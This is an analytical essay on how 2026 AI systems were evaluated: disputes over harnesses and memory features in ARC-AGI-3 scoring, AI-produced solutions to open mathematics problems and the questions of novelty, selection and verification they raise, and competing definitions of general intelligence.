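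Suppose four people complete a level in 8, 9, 12 and 30 moves. The baseline is 9 under the original rule, 12 under the current one and 10.5 under the ordinary definition of a median. A system that takes 18 moves would score 25%, 44% or 34%, respectively. ARC Prize says its changes to the scoring raised results by only about half a percentage point, but AI scores were close to zero at the time. All three baselines exclude people who never completed the level.

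### From 0.5% to 62.7%

The table gives scores on the semi-private games, in rough order of release:

| Model | Harness | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | ARC Prize's | 0.20% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | ARC Prize's | 0.50% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | ARC Prize's | 0.18% |
| GPT-5.5 | ARC Prize's | 0.43% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | ARC Prize's | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | ARC Prize's | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | ARC Prize's | 62.7% |
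| GPT-6 Astra | With OpenAI's memory features | 99.9% |

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examines why the earlier models did so badly. ARC Prize used coding agents to compare 160 replays, including the models' written reasoning, with the correct strategy for each game, and people then checked the findings. GPT-5.5 didn't reveal its reasoning in the scored runs, so ARC Prize relied on a separate run in which it prompted the model to explain itself.

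Most often, the models identified what a control did but not how to use it. In the game cd82, Opus 4.7 had identified by its fourth move that one key rotated the container, and by its sixth that another applied the paint. It never combined the two to copy the picture, and scored zero.

The models also mistook the games for familiar ones. GPT-5.5 treated one as Breakout, the arcade game with a ball and a wall of bricks, because something on the screen looked similar, and it wasted moves testing ideas based on Breakout's rules. This resembles answering an altered riddle with the solution to the original.

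A model could clear a level without understanding it. In the game ka59, Opus 4.7 wrongly assumed that clicking teleported its character. It still won the first level in 37 moves, because that level could be won despite the mistake. The second level required pushing objects and matching shapes, and the model never recovered from its wrong assumption.

The two models failed in different ways. Opus 4.7 tended to settle quickly on a theory and act on it even when it was false. GPT-5.5 considered a wider range of theories, including correct ones, but kept revisiting what kind of game it was playing.

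### Whether memory belongs to the model

ARC Prize designed its harness to give models very little help. The harness shows the model the screen and tells it to win, but provides no tools. ARC Prize chose this design because people who know the games can build a lot of their own understanding into a harness, and the score would then partly measure that understanding. The official scores are meant to measure developer-aware generalisation.

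ARC Prize concludes that a harness engineered for certain games doesn't help with unfamiliar ones. Its main evidence came from a harness that researchers at Duke University built around Claude Opus 4.6, which let the model run Python code to search its record of earlier moves. On a version of the game tr87, the harness raised the model's score from 0% to 97.1%. On bp35, the model scored 0% with or without the harness.

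The comparison doesn't fully establish this. ARC Prize names three games that the researchers had worked with, and tr87 isn't one of them. Unless they had seen tr87 some other way, the 97.1% score is evidence that the harness did transfer to a new game. The failure on bp35 could also be due to the game's difficulty. It is among the hardest games for people, and one in seven players finished it, compared with half for tr87.

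ARC Prize also takes the 97.1% score as proof that models can read the grids well enough. That holds for tr87, but a result from one game doesn't prove it for the others. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues nearly the opposite, that perception affects scores on this test more than planning does.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) objects to ARC Prize's harness on different grounds, pointing out that it discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. The model could still see its past moves and the short notes it had written beside them. The harness also dropped the oldest part of the record of play once it passed 175,000 characters. Each screen has 4,096 cells, so the record could hold at most about 42 screens. People need about 50 moves for one of the later levels in the game vc33, so the start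 of that level would be dropped before a model finished it.

OpenAI turned on two features that it uses in its own products. *Retained reasoning* keeps the model's private thinking from one move to the next. *Compaction* replaces a long record with a summary instead of cutting off the beginning. With both features on, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced a sixth as much text.

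This suggests another explanation for some of the earlier failures. GPT-5.5 kept reconsidering what kind of game it was playing, as one would expect if it lost most of its reasoning after every move. The explanation fits Opus 4.7 less well, because that model held on to its theories for too long, and better memory might have preserved its mistakes.

When Astra came out, ARC Prize tested it both ways at six settings for how much the model reasons. Its own harness is now called "Standard", and the version with OpenAI's memory features is called "Provider Adapter". ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores below for the semi-private games. The costs are its totals divided by the 55 games:

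| Reasoning effort | Standard: score | Standard: cost per game | Provider Adapter: score | Provider Adapter: cost per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | $475 | 98.6% | $315 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $678 | 98.4% | $330 |
| High | 54.8% | $740 | 99.9% | $342 |
| Medium | 38.6% | $874 | 98.4% | $351 |
| Low | 17.5% | $694 | 98.0% | $387 |
| None | 35.2% | $905 | 96.7% | $426 |

Astra's score of 62.7% seems to reflect many unfinished games, though it could also have got that score by finishing every level with about 26% more moves than people. Across the public and semi-private games and all six settings, Astra completed the game with both harnesses in only 167 cases, out of 480 if ARC Prize ran every setting on all 80 games. Astra scored nearly full marks with the Provider Adapter, so most of the gap between the harnesses must come from games it didn't finish with the Standard harness.

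ARC Prize defends the Standard harness as a fair way to compare companies because every model works under the same conditions. The model can write notes to itself, and deciding what to write down is part of the task. ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games this way. Outsiders can also read these notes, but not the private reasoning that the Provider Adapter preserves.

OpenAI argues that its models learned to work with their earlier reasoning available and that its customers use them that way, so a test that removes that reasoning measures a setup hardly anyone uses. The comparison with people favours OpenAI on this point. ARC Prize's policy is to treat people and machines alike, and its human players had no notepad but could remember what they had been thinking a moment earlier.

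ARC Prize's own reasoning in April also makes it hard to exclude memory altogether. The organisation allowed models to use tools hidden behind a company's interface because it could not see them. It also expected the best general ideas from harnesses to move into the models' own software, as chain-of-thought prompting had done on the way to OpenAI's o1. If OpenAI had made retained reasoning automatic instead of optional, it might have counted as part of the model without dispute, so where a company puts a piece of software is a poor test of what belongs to the system.

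A more useful question is whether a harness contains knowledge of the games. Chollet similarly rules out harnesses "custom-made to solve the benchmark" but accepts general settings available to every customer, according to Noqta, a company blog. The Provider Adapter appears to be acceptable by this standard. The documented changes affect what the model remembers and contain no advice about how to play, although Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports warnings that Astra's scores depend on heavy prompt optimisation.

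Astra's 99.9% is a reasonable measure of what it can do with its memory intact, but comparing it with older results is misleading. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* puts the score in a table beside 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.2% for Claude Opus 5, and mentions the different harness only in a footnote. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the like-for-like comparison with Sol is 62.7% against 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement. TNW also says that Nvidia built a harness with which Claude Opus 5 cleared every level. If those levels were from the public games, the result is weak evidence of how that system would do on hidden ones.

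### Astra with reasoning set to "none"

With the Provider Adapter, Astra scored 96.7% even with its reasoning effort set to "none". TNW concludes that the harness mattered more than the amount of reasoning. That is correct for these runs, since changing the harness at this setting added 61.5 points, while raising the effort within the Provider Adapter added at most 3.2.

Astra may still have solved the games by reasoning. The setting controls the private thinking before each reply, but the model may also write visible text with its move, which can serve as a chain of thought. Because a game takes many moves, a model that writes one useful line per move and can see its earlier lines has written a long piece of reasoning by the end.

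The costs also suggest that Astra still reasoned when its effort was set to "none". With the Provider Adapter, the run at "none" cost about $426 per game, compared with $315 at the highest effort. Some of this cost may come from rereading the record before each move, so it isn't a direct measure of reasoning. But the lower setting didn't reduce the computation that users would have paid for.

If "none" does switch off private reasoning, there was no such reasoning to retain, and the gain from 35.2% to 96.7% must have come from other differences in how the two harnesses handle the record. Access to a good record of the game would then matter more than long thought before each move. A stricter experiment would keep the Provider Adapter but limit Astra's replies to its moves. If Astra still scored above 90%, the case that these games need written reasoning would be much weaker, and the network's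 internal computation would explain more of the score.

With the Standard harness, more reasoning did improve scores, from 17.5% at low effort to 62.7% at the maximum. This is presumably because a model that has to interpret the game afresh on each move needs more reasoning to do it. The score at "none" was 35.2%, higher than at low effort, possibly because a model without private reasoning puts more into its visible notes, which the harness keeps. However, ARC Prize's policy is to run each test once, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

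### Fewer moves than people

At maximum effort with the Provider Adapter, Astra needed fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. Before the release, ARC Prize had thought that a machine able to solve the games might still need far more exploration than a person, in which case the number of moves would still separate people from AI.

It now says that this remains true of brute-force methods, but that leading models make almost no progress until they understand how a game works, and then play about as efficiently as people. This bears on the view that such systems succeed only by trying huge numbers of possibilities. Astra may have considered many possibilities internally, but it didn't need to try them in the game.

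Astra's notes give some idea of how it did this. In one game with extending and rotating parts, it invented a shorthand for the length of each part, the position of each button and a sequence of planned changes. ARC Prize had seen other models do something similar, but not as precisely or compactly.

ARC Prize also ran Astra in a harness called PRO-LONG, which let it write and run code. In a maze game with guards, Astra first wrote a program to find a route. It then added programs for combat and the guards' patrols, and another to compare its predictions with what happened on the screen. This is the same kind of search as in the Game of 24, except that Astra also had to write the rules it searched with. The human players didn't have these tools, so ARC Prize treats the results as the combined performance of the model and its software.

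The comparison with people has limits. The players earned their bonus for finishing games, however many moves they took, and pressing a key to see what happens is often quicker than thinking it through. Astra didn't know how it would be scored either, but it could think at length before each move. Its best run cost about $342 per game, while ARC Prize paid people about $13 per game they tried, before bonuses. Astra used experience more efficiently than people did, which is what the test was designed to measure, but it cost more.

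A low number of moves also does not show that Astra learns the games in the way people do. *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (2026) recorded 64 people thinking aloud as they played, and they completed 144 games in total. Comparing their exploration and planning with the records of models, including Astra's, could help researchers find out whether Astra learns similarly.

### After Astra

Under the standard set in the April paper, a system beats ARC-AGI-3 if it matches human efficiency across the private games the first time it sees them. Astra has matched human efficiency on the semi-private set with the Provider Adapter. ARC Prize calls this meaningful progress towards generalisation but does not claim that Astra is AGI, although OpenAI used the launch to announce an AGI era.

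ARC Prize had said at the outset that a perfect score would not prove general intelligence. Its games have a narrow format, fixed rules and a definite way to win, and the same move in the same situation always has the same result. Few problems outside games have all these features. According to TNW, ARC Prize co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet".

Astra's training data is another reason for doubt. In April, ARC Prize warned that companies could train models on large numbers of artificial games resembling its own. OpenAI says in a footnote that the changes to the harness don't target ARC-AGI-3, but this statement doesn't cover Astra's training data. Keeping the hidden games different from the public ones makes this kind of preparation harder, but a company could still train a model on invented games with a much wider range of mechanics.

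Success on games from other sources would help to answer this. OpenAI cites a daily challenge that GPT-5.6 Sol beat in Slay the Spire 2, a game released after the model's training data ended. But the game is a sequel, and the training data could have included a great deal about the first game.

ARC Prize's 2026 contest tests much smaller systems. Entries run without internet access, and *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* gives the limits as one graphics processor and nine hours, so nobody can enter a model like Astra. ARC Prize has awarded the first interim prizes, worth $37,500 in total, and the final results are due on 4 December 2026. A high score in the contest would suggest that these games don't require a very large general model, as the results from small networks suggested for ARC-AGI-1.

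ARC Prize has not announced a successor to ARC-AGI-3. It says it is considering how to test whether AI systems can improve themselves and whether they can innovate in open-ended ways, where nobody has defined success in advance.

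## Unsolved problems as a test

ARC Prize can keep its games hidden, but it can't rule out that a company trained a model on similar ones. Unsolved research problems avoid part of this difficulty. If nobody knows the answer to a problem, the answer can't be in the training data, and the developers can't have built it into the system.

In 2026, AI systems began to solve well-known open problems in mathematics. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) treats such results as proof that AI can contribute to research. How much more a result shows depends on how new the solution was, who chose the problem, and how many other problems the same system failed to solve.

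### What counts as a new result

A problem can look unsolved because its solution has gone unnoticed. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that in October 2025 Kevin Weil, a manager at OpenAI, announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists Erdős's problems, replied that "open" on his site meant only that he didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found published papers that he had missed, which is useful but isn't the same as solving a new problem.

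A new answer can also come from a known method. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, say that many of the Erdős problems solved by AI were obscure and needed only straightforward changes to well-known techniques. They make an exception for three problems that had been the subject of many papers, and they call the solutions to these a watershed. One of the three is the unit distance problem, which an OpenAI model resolved in May 2026.

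They also cite a lecture by the mathematician Terence Tao, who describes contamination in mathematics as a matter of degree. At one extreme, the full solution is already in the literature and the model reproduces it. Towards the other, the model combines known results in a way that would count as research if a person did it. It can be hard to tell where a solution falls, because even a famous problem may be solved by a small change that everyone had overlooked. Solving an open problem therefore guarantees a new answer, but the model may have had to work out only a small part of it.

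Ten results that OpenAI announced in August 2026 led to a dispute of this kind. The company said that nobody had made progress on the main result of these problems for at least a decade. According to Scientific American, experts who read the proofs found that two of the most exciting used ideas from recent papers without citing them properly. This means the model started closer to the solution than the announcement implied. It doesn't make the results worthless, because human mathematicians also build on recent papers.

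Tao also complains that companies announce their successes but not their failures, and often leave out the cost and the amount of human guidance. Ten solved problems are stronger evidence of a model's ability if it tried twelve than if it tried ten thousand.

### A fixed list and a fixed budget

Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, built a benchmark to address these complaints. Bloom chose 68 conjectures from the 652 problems still open on his site, taking only those whose solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal if a person had found it. A model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. It gets one attempt per conjecture, with $300 of computation and 72 hours. It has no internet access or human help, but it can search an offline collection of 476,000 mathematics papers.

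Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives the first results. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, in 15 and 16 hours. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 solved none. Astra also disproved a third conjecture during the same run, but Epoch didn't count it because doing so cost $405.

Epoch then gave Astra more attempts, many with larger budgets. Across all its attempts, Astra solved five of the conjectures at least once:

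| Problem number | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

These attempts cost over $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the benchmark run. Most of the extra spending produced no solutions. Epoch made 172 attempts on 56 of the other conjectures, and all failed. With a 2% chance of success on each attempt, Astra would have failed all 172 only about 3% of the time. Its chances therefore varied widely between problems, as GPT-4's did in the Game of 24. Astra solved a few problems nearly every time and had little or no chance on most of the rest.

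Problem 1 concerns sets of numbers in which no two selections add up to the same total. The numbers 1, 2, 4 and 8 form such a set. So do 3, 5, 6 and 7, and their largest member is smaller. Erdős asked in 1931 how small the largest member of such a set of n numbers can be, and conjectured that it is always at least some fixed fraction of 2^n. Mathematicians had found sets in which the fraction was about 0.22. Astra proved that the fraction can be as small as anyone likes if n is large enough, so the conjecture is false.

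Astra's proof uses linear algebra to show that such sets exist, but it doesn't indicate how large n has to be. While trying to understand the proof, Bloom found that the argument was more natural in terms of lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. He and Adamczewski say that mathematicians have yet to digest any of the five solutions properly, so it is too early to tell how much in them is new.

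Some evidence suggests that Astra wasn't reproducing a forgotten source. On a first look, Adamczewski and Bloom found three distinct arguments among its six disproofs of problem 74, and three among its four proofs of problem 126. A model that had memorised one solution would be more likely to give the same argument each time. However, its two disproofs of problem 1 were essentially the same.

The 3% score probably understates Astra's mathematical ability, because a model can find a correct argument and fail to write it in Lean. The unit distance proof took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical language but 1.2 million lines in Lean, mainly because it relied on a deep theorem that nobody had put into Lean's library. The choice of problems also lowers the score. Bloom chose from problems that were still open in August 2026. By then, AI systems had solved many of the easier Erdős problems and, by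 his rough estimate, three to five that were as significant as those on his list.

The list also shows how quickly such a score goes out of date. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), people and AI systems had between them solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October, and many of those solutions came in a single release of results from OpenAI.

The benchmark is less clear as evidence about search. Astra could test its ideas in Lean for 16 hours, which is a form of search with an exact verifier, but Epoch didn't run it without that opportunity. Elaborate software is probably not the main cause of Astra's success, because on an earlier set of open conjectures, the literature collection and more complex agent that Epoch used here did no better than a basic agent with few tools.

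### Questions with unpublished answers

A model may fail on an open problem because nobody could solve it with present methods. The First Proof project avoids this by using questions that mathematicians have answered in their own research but not yet published. The questions are known to have short proofs, and neither the questions nor the proofs had appeared online.

In the first round, in February 2026, entrants had a week to get their AI systems to solve ten such questions. OpenAI tried all ten with an internal model and pointed out, in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), that it is hard to tell whether such proofs are correct without expert review. Harvey's report (2026) is headlined *OpenAI Just Solved 5 of 10 ‘Impossible’ Math Problems*. Howlett (2026), in *First Proof is AI’s toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*, concluded that AI was not about to replace mathematicians.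 The entrants ran the systems themselves, so the organisers had little control over how much human help each system had.

The organisers changed this in the second round by running four AI systems themselves. Thirty experts reviewed the 39 submissions without knowing their source, with two or three reviewing each. They also judged novelty, clarity and the accuracy of citations, as they would for a journal. Seven of the ten questions received at least one passing answer.

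This is a far higher success rate than Astra's on the Erdős problems, but someone had recently answered each First Proof question with a short proof, so current methods were enough to answer it. Most of the Erdős problems on Bloom's list had remained unsolved despite decades of effort. The two results suggest that in 2026 AI systems could do much of what a specialist does in an ordinary research paper, but could only occasionally solve problems that many specialists could not.

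### Problems that a program can score

Some open problems ask for an object instead of a proof, and a program can measure how good the object is. In problem 1, for example, a program could check that all of a set's totals differ, then score the set higher if its largest number is smaller. It would rate 3, 5, 6 and 7 above 1, 2, 4 and 8.

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve works on problems of this type. Like AlexNot on the ARC puzzles, it evolves programs, but a language model makes the changes and an automatic scorer grades the programs' output. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano, Tao and Wagner (2025) tried it on 67 problems in analysis, combinatorics, geometry and number theory. It matched the best known result on most of them and improved on it in several.

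The results cover a whole list of problems, so readers can see roughly how often the method works. Search is clearly responsible, because the system consists of little else. But people chose each problem and wrote its scorer, which is a considerable part of the work. Finding a better object also doesn't usually settle a general question. Erdős's conjecture is about all values of n, so no list of good sets with 4, 5 or 6 members could have disproved it. Astra had to prove something about infinitely many sets, most of them too large to write down.

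Scoring programs can also make mistakes. Adamczewski and Bloom report that Epoch removed two problems from another of its benchmarks in July 2026 because their scoring programs would not reliably recognise correct solutions. Epoch estimates that 10 to 40% of the problems on that benchmark have no solution of the required form.

A formal proof is safer, but it settles only the exact statement that someone typed in. Adamczewski and Bloom describe how Tsoukalas and colleagues ran a proof-searching system on 353 formal statements of Erdős problems. The system settled nine statements from seven problems, but it clearly resolved only four of those problems, because some of the statements were weaker variants or single parts of a longer question.

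### What the companies report

The most famous results have come from inside the AI companies. OpenAI used GPT-5.6 Sol to produce a proof of the *cycle double cover conjecture*, which is more than half a century old. It says that in any network of points and lines where no single line is the only link between two parts, one can choose a set of loops that uses every line exactly twice. In a cube, for instance, the outlines of the six faces do this because each edge belongs to two faces. Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture* reports that the company told the model not to give up, and that it timed the announcement of the proof to coincide with the model's full public release.

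An encouraging prompt contains no mathematics, so it hardly counts as human help. The larger problem is that one announced proof doesn't show the success rate, and neither did the ten August results. OpenAI said it had spent less than $2,000 on each, but the programmer Simon Willison (2026) noticed that it didn't say how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without solving them.

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced a much larger set of results, from an unreleased internal model. Each result took on average about as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. The release contained 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026), OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems.

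That suggests a success rate of about 9%. This is a rough estimate because some of the 372 groups contain partial progress instead of full solutions. OpenAI also published only the results it judged significant, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, so the model may have solved others. Because the company didn't list the failures, outsiders can't check whether the successes were mostly problems of one kind.

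It is also unclear who chose the problems. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that several mathematicians doubted that anyone at OpenAI would have thought of some of the questions, which were very specialised or went against expert opinion. They suspected that the model had posed these questions itself. OpenAI didn't respond when Scientific American asked about this. If the mathematicians are right, some of the problems were "open" only because nobody had tried them. But a model that can pose questions worth answering has an ability that the Erdős benchmark doesn't test.

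OpenAI told Scientific American that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent. The exceptions included a major result related to the Riemann hypothesis. In Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, the mathematician Andrew Sutherland says that people should treat OpenAI's account as unverified until they can use the model and repeat the results. AGMAI, a group of nine mathematicians who advise AI companies without pay, had recommended that the companies disclose their prompts and computing costs. Engadget notes that OpenAI published neither the prompts nor the computing time for individual problems.

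Much of the release still needs checking. At first, only 127 of the solved problems came with a Lean proof, about a third of the 372 groups. Infobae puts the share at about 42% of the main results. Within a day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), the error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on. OpenAI also revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*.

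Errors came to light almost immediately in 17 of the 722 manuscripts, which would be a low error rate if no others were faulty. Sutherland expects most of the proofs to be correct or fixable, but some to contain errors, possibly serious ones. Finding these errors will be slow. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who couldn't make sense of the paper on one of his favourite problems.

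The strongest part of the release is its solutions to problems on Bloom's list. Bloom had chosen those problems before OpenAI published anything about them, so the company couldn't have selected them to suit its model. The problems were still unsolved in August, and the solutions include Lean proofs. The release doesn't report the cost of each solution or the number of attempts behind it.

In September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for fluid motion and carries a million-dollar prize. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) describes a study led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge, which found that OpenAI's Lean proof does not match the argument in the accompanying paper. Hansen thinks the Lean version does reflect a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.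 If so, the result could be correct while the argument in the paper remains unchecked.

The same problem raised concerns about a form of contamination that can't be detected by searching published literature. Two mathematicians who had been working on the problem, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, alleged that OpenAI had drawn on their unpublished data and ideas, which OpenAI denied. Whoever is right, people may already have partly solved a problem that has no published solution.

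On 26 October, OpenAI announced three more results, and the evidence for them varies. One is a claimed disproof of the *exponential time hypothesis*, a long-standing assumption about how slow certain computations must be. OpenAI published the proof with a Lean version, and Inc. Russia reports that three specialists agreed to check it, two of whom helped formulate the hypothesis in 1999. Another is a claimed proof that Yang–Mills theory, a theory in physics, is mathematically sound. OpenAI is withholding the 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists examines it. The proof shouldn't count as evidence of what the model can do until outsiders can read it.

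### Research without an exact check

Most research has no exact verifier like Lean. Two cases from outside mathematics turned out less well.

In September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. The New York Times then reported that a group in Copenhagen had studied the system for four years and said it had shared its findings with Claude. If so, the model may have got the important information from a conversation instead of its training data. A search of the published literature would not have found that information, so judging what the model contributed in such cases requires a record of everything people told it.

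Kirgis and colleagues (2026) used a more controlled design. They gave AI agents research questions from machine-learning papers that had not yet been published, and asked the papers' authors to judge the results. As in First Proof, the judges had already worked on the question and the model couldn't have read their answer. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 did all the engineering, but the authors rejected both pieces of research. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the two papers gave similar results.

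Two papers are too few to establish a success rate. Still, the agents could write the code and run the experiments, so their difficulty must have been elsewhere, perhaps in deciding which experiments would answer the question. The equivalent in mathematics is deciding what to prove. Adamczewski and Bloom quote the mathematician Daniel Litt, who says he often finds it much harder to discover the statements of crucial lemmas, the intermediate results in a proof, than to prove them. Astra must have found some useful lemmas to solve the Erdős problems, but a person had supplied the final statement in each case. A benchmark that starts from a stated conjecture can't test whether a model would have come up with that conjecture.

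### Models trained only on old text

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a test that comes closer to this. Developers would train a model only on text from before a scientific discovery and see whether it could make the discovery. His example is a model whose knowledge stops in 1911, four years before Einstein completed the general theory of relativity.

The discovery here is certainly important, and it was within reach, because someone made it with the knowledge of the time. Judges also know what a correct answer looks like. Above all, the developers would control the whole training set.

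The cut-off year affects how hard the test is. By 1911, Einstein had published the idea that gravity and acceleration have the same local effects and used it to predict that gravity bends light. A model with a 1911 cut-off would therefore have some of the main ideas. Experimenters could learn more by training several models with earlier and earlier cut-offs and finding where they stop succeeding.

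A failure would be hard to interpret because the model might be poorly trained in general. Far less text survives from before 1911 than the trillions of words used to train a modern model. A success could be misleading if later knowledge leaked into the training. Old books often survive in later editions with modern introductions, and a few pages about Einstein would spoil the experiment. Training the model to reason could also cause a leak if a modern model wrote the practice problems or graded the answers.

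Researchers can already run a smaller version of Hassabis's test with existing models. As of 29 October, no model that Epoch had tested had a published knowledge cut-off later than June 2026, and all 17 solutions to problems on Bloom's list came after that. A researcher could give those models the 17 problems, knowing that none of the models learned the solutions in training. A failure would be more informative than usual, because the problem would be known to be solvable. But the researcher would still be giving the model a precise conjecture, whereas in Hassabis's test the model could receive only the physics of 1911 and have to work out for itself what was wrong with it.

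## What general intelligence is taken to require

People who accept every score reported so far can still disagree about whether GPT-6 Astra is generally intelligent, because they define general intelligence differently. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026) sorts the definitions by whether a system must already be able to do a task or only be able to learn it, and by which tasks count. An apprentice plumber who can learn to fit a boiler but can't yet do it would pass under some definitions and fail under others, as would a machine that can fit boilers but can't learn anything else.

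### Learning any skill as efficiently as a person

François Chollet and ARC Prize treat learning as the main requirement for general intelligence. *ARC-AGI-3* defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill that people can, as efficiently as they do. The best argument for this definition is that developers can make a system good at one task with enough data or programming, as they did in chess and Go, without making it better at anything else. Nobody can prepare a system for every task in advance, so at some point it has to learn.

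Efficiency, though, depends on which resource is measured. *ARC-AGI-3* lists data, time, computation and risk as resources that a system could save, but counts only moves in a game, a choice it calls an "opinionated decision". Astra is now more efficient than the typical player in moves, but probably far less efficient in energy. ARC Prize estimates that a player's brain uses about 0.067 cents' worth of electricity per game, while Astra's best run cost about $342 per game, some 500,000 times as much. The price of computation covers more than electricity, so the true energy gap is smaller. Neither figure includes Astra's training on a vast amount of text, or the player's childhood and arguably several hundred million years of evolution. The same result can therefore meet the definition or fail it depending on the unit, and no experiment can establish which unit is right.

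ARC Prize doesn't treat passing one test as sufficient for general intelligence. It describes its series of tests as measuring the "residual gap" between AI and people, and it changes the tests as AI improves. Chollet has said that AGI will have arrived when it is no longer possible to devise tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. This criterion stays the same when the tests change, and a system could in principle meet it.

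*ARC-AGI-3* also gives a reason to expect the gap to last. It argues that reasoning models can automate a field only if the base model already knows enough about it and the field provides exact feedback on whether an answer is right. On this account, the models still depend on training for particular tasks, but they now learn chains of reasoning for those tasks.

The evidence for this is mixed. Reasoning models have done best in mathematics and programming, and the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested did much worse at research questions that had no exact check. Astra's success on the hidden games fits less well, because the model had to work out what counted as winning before it could check anything. Still, the end of each level was an exact signal, and OpenAI may have trained Astra on similar games.

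The contrast with people also seems exaggerated. A good lawyer can't reason about how proteins fold before learning some biochemistry, so any real difference must be in how quickly people learn what they need. Someone could test this by writing a textbook for an invented subject in which no program can mark the answers. Students and models would both study it, and examiners would grade their essays without knowing who wrote them.

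### Doing many things well, by whatever means

Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argued in *Nature* in February 2026 that current AI already has general intelligence. Johnson describes three tiers of evidence in the University of California's account of the article. The lowest is basic literacy and adequate conversation. The next includes gold-medal performance in olympiads, PhD-level problem-solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The highest is revolutionary scientific discovery. Chen and his co-authors think leading language models already meet the first two.

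Some people judge machines much as they judge other people. Patients don't ask how many practice questions a doctor needed to pass her exams, or conclude that she lacks general intelligence because she never revolutionised medicine. On this view, it looks like a double standard to demand that a system also learn as people do if it can already converse, solve hard problems in many fields and cope with practical ones.

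*Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, a 2023 Noema essay by Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig, made the case even earlier. It compares the language models of the time to ENIAC, a slow and unreliable machine from 1945 that is now recognised as the first general-purpose electronic computer. The comparison usefully separates generality from competence. But ENIAC's generality followed from its instructions, which allowed sequences, loops and conditions. Nothing comparable guarantees what a trained language model can do, so people have to test it.

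*Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post, objects that Chen and his co-authors slip from "general intelligence" to "AGI". "General intelligence" may mean only competence in many fields, whereas OpenAI's charter, quoted in Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

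OpenAI's leaders have been less exact. At Astra's launch, its president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believed that OpenAI had reached AGI, but he left users to decide whether Astra qualified (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). He also called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" (in a report quoted by Siegler, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*). Days earlier, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had reportedly called it "a very poorly defined term". The launch materials contained no formal claim of AGI.

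The charter's standard is much harder to meet than Brockman's. Astra scored 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, a set of realistic office tasks, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, which tests whether a model can automate multi-step workflows. These scores don't measure how much of the economy's work Astra can do. Without human scores for comparison, they also can't show whether Astra outperforms people at these tasks, let alone at most paid work, much of which is physical.

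Breadth is also a poor reason to single out Astra. In OpenAI's launch table, Astra scores 61.2 on an index that combines many tests, compared with 60.9 for the previous model and 65.7 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. If breadth and level of performance are the criteria, the "AGI era" either began before Astra or hasn't begun.

### Whether the process matters

In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman praises Alan Turing for avoiding the question of what intelligence is. In 1950, Turing proposed asking instead whether a judge could tell a machine from a person in conversation, a test based only on results.

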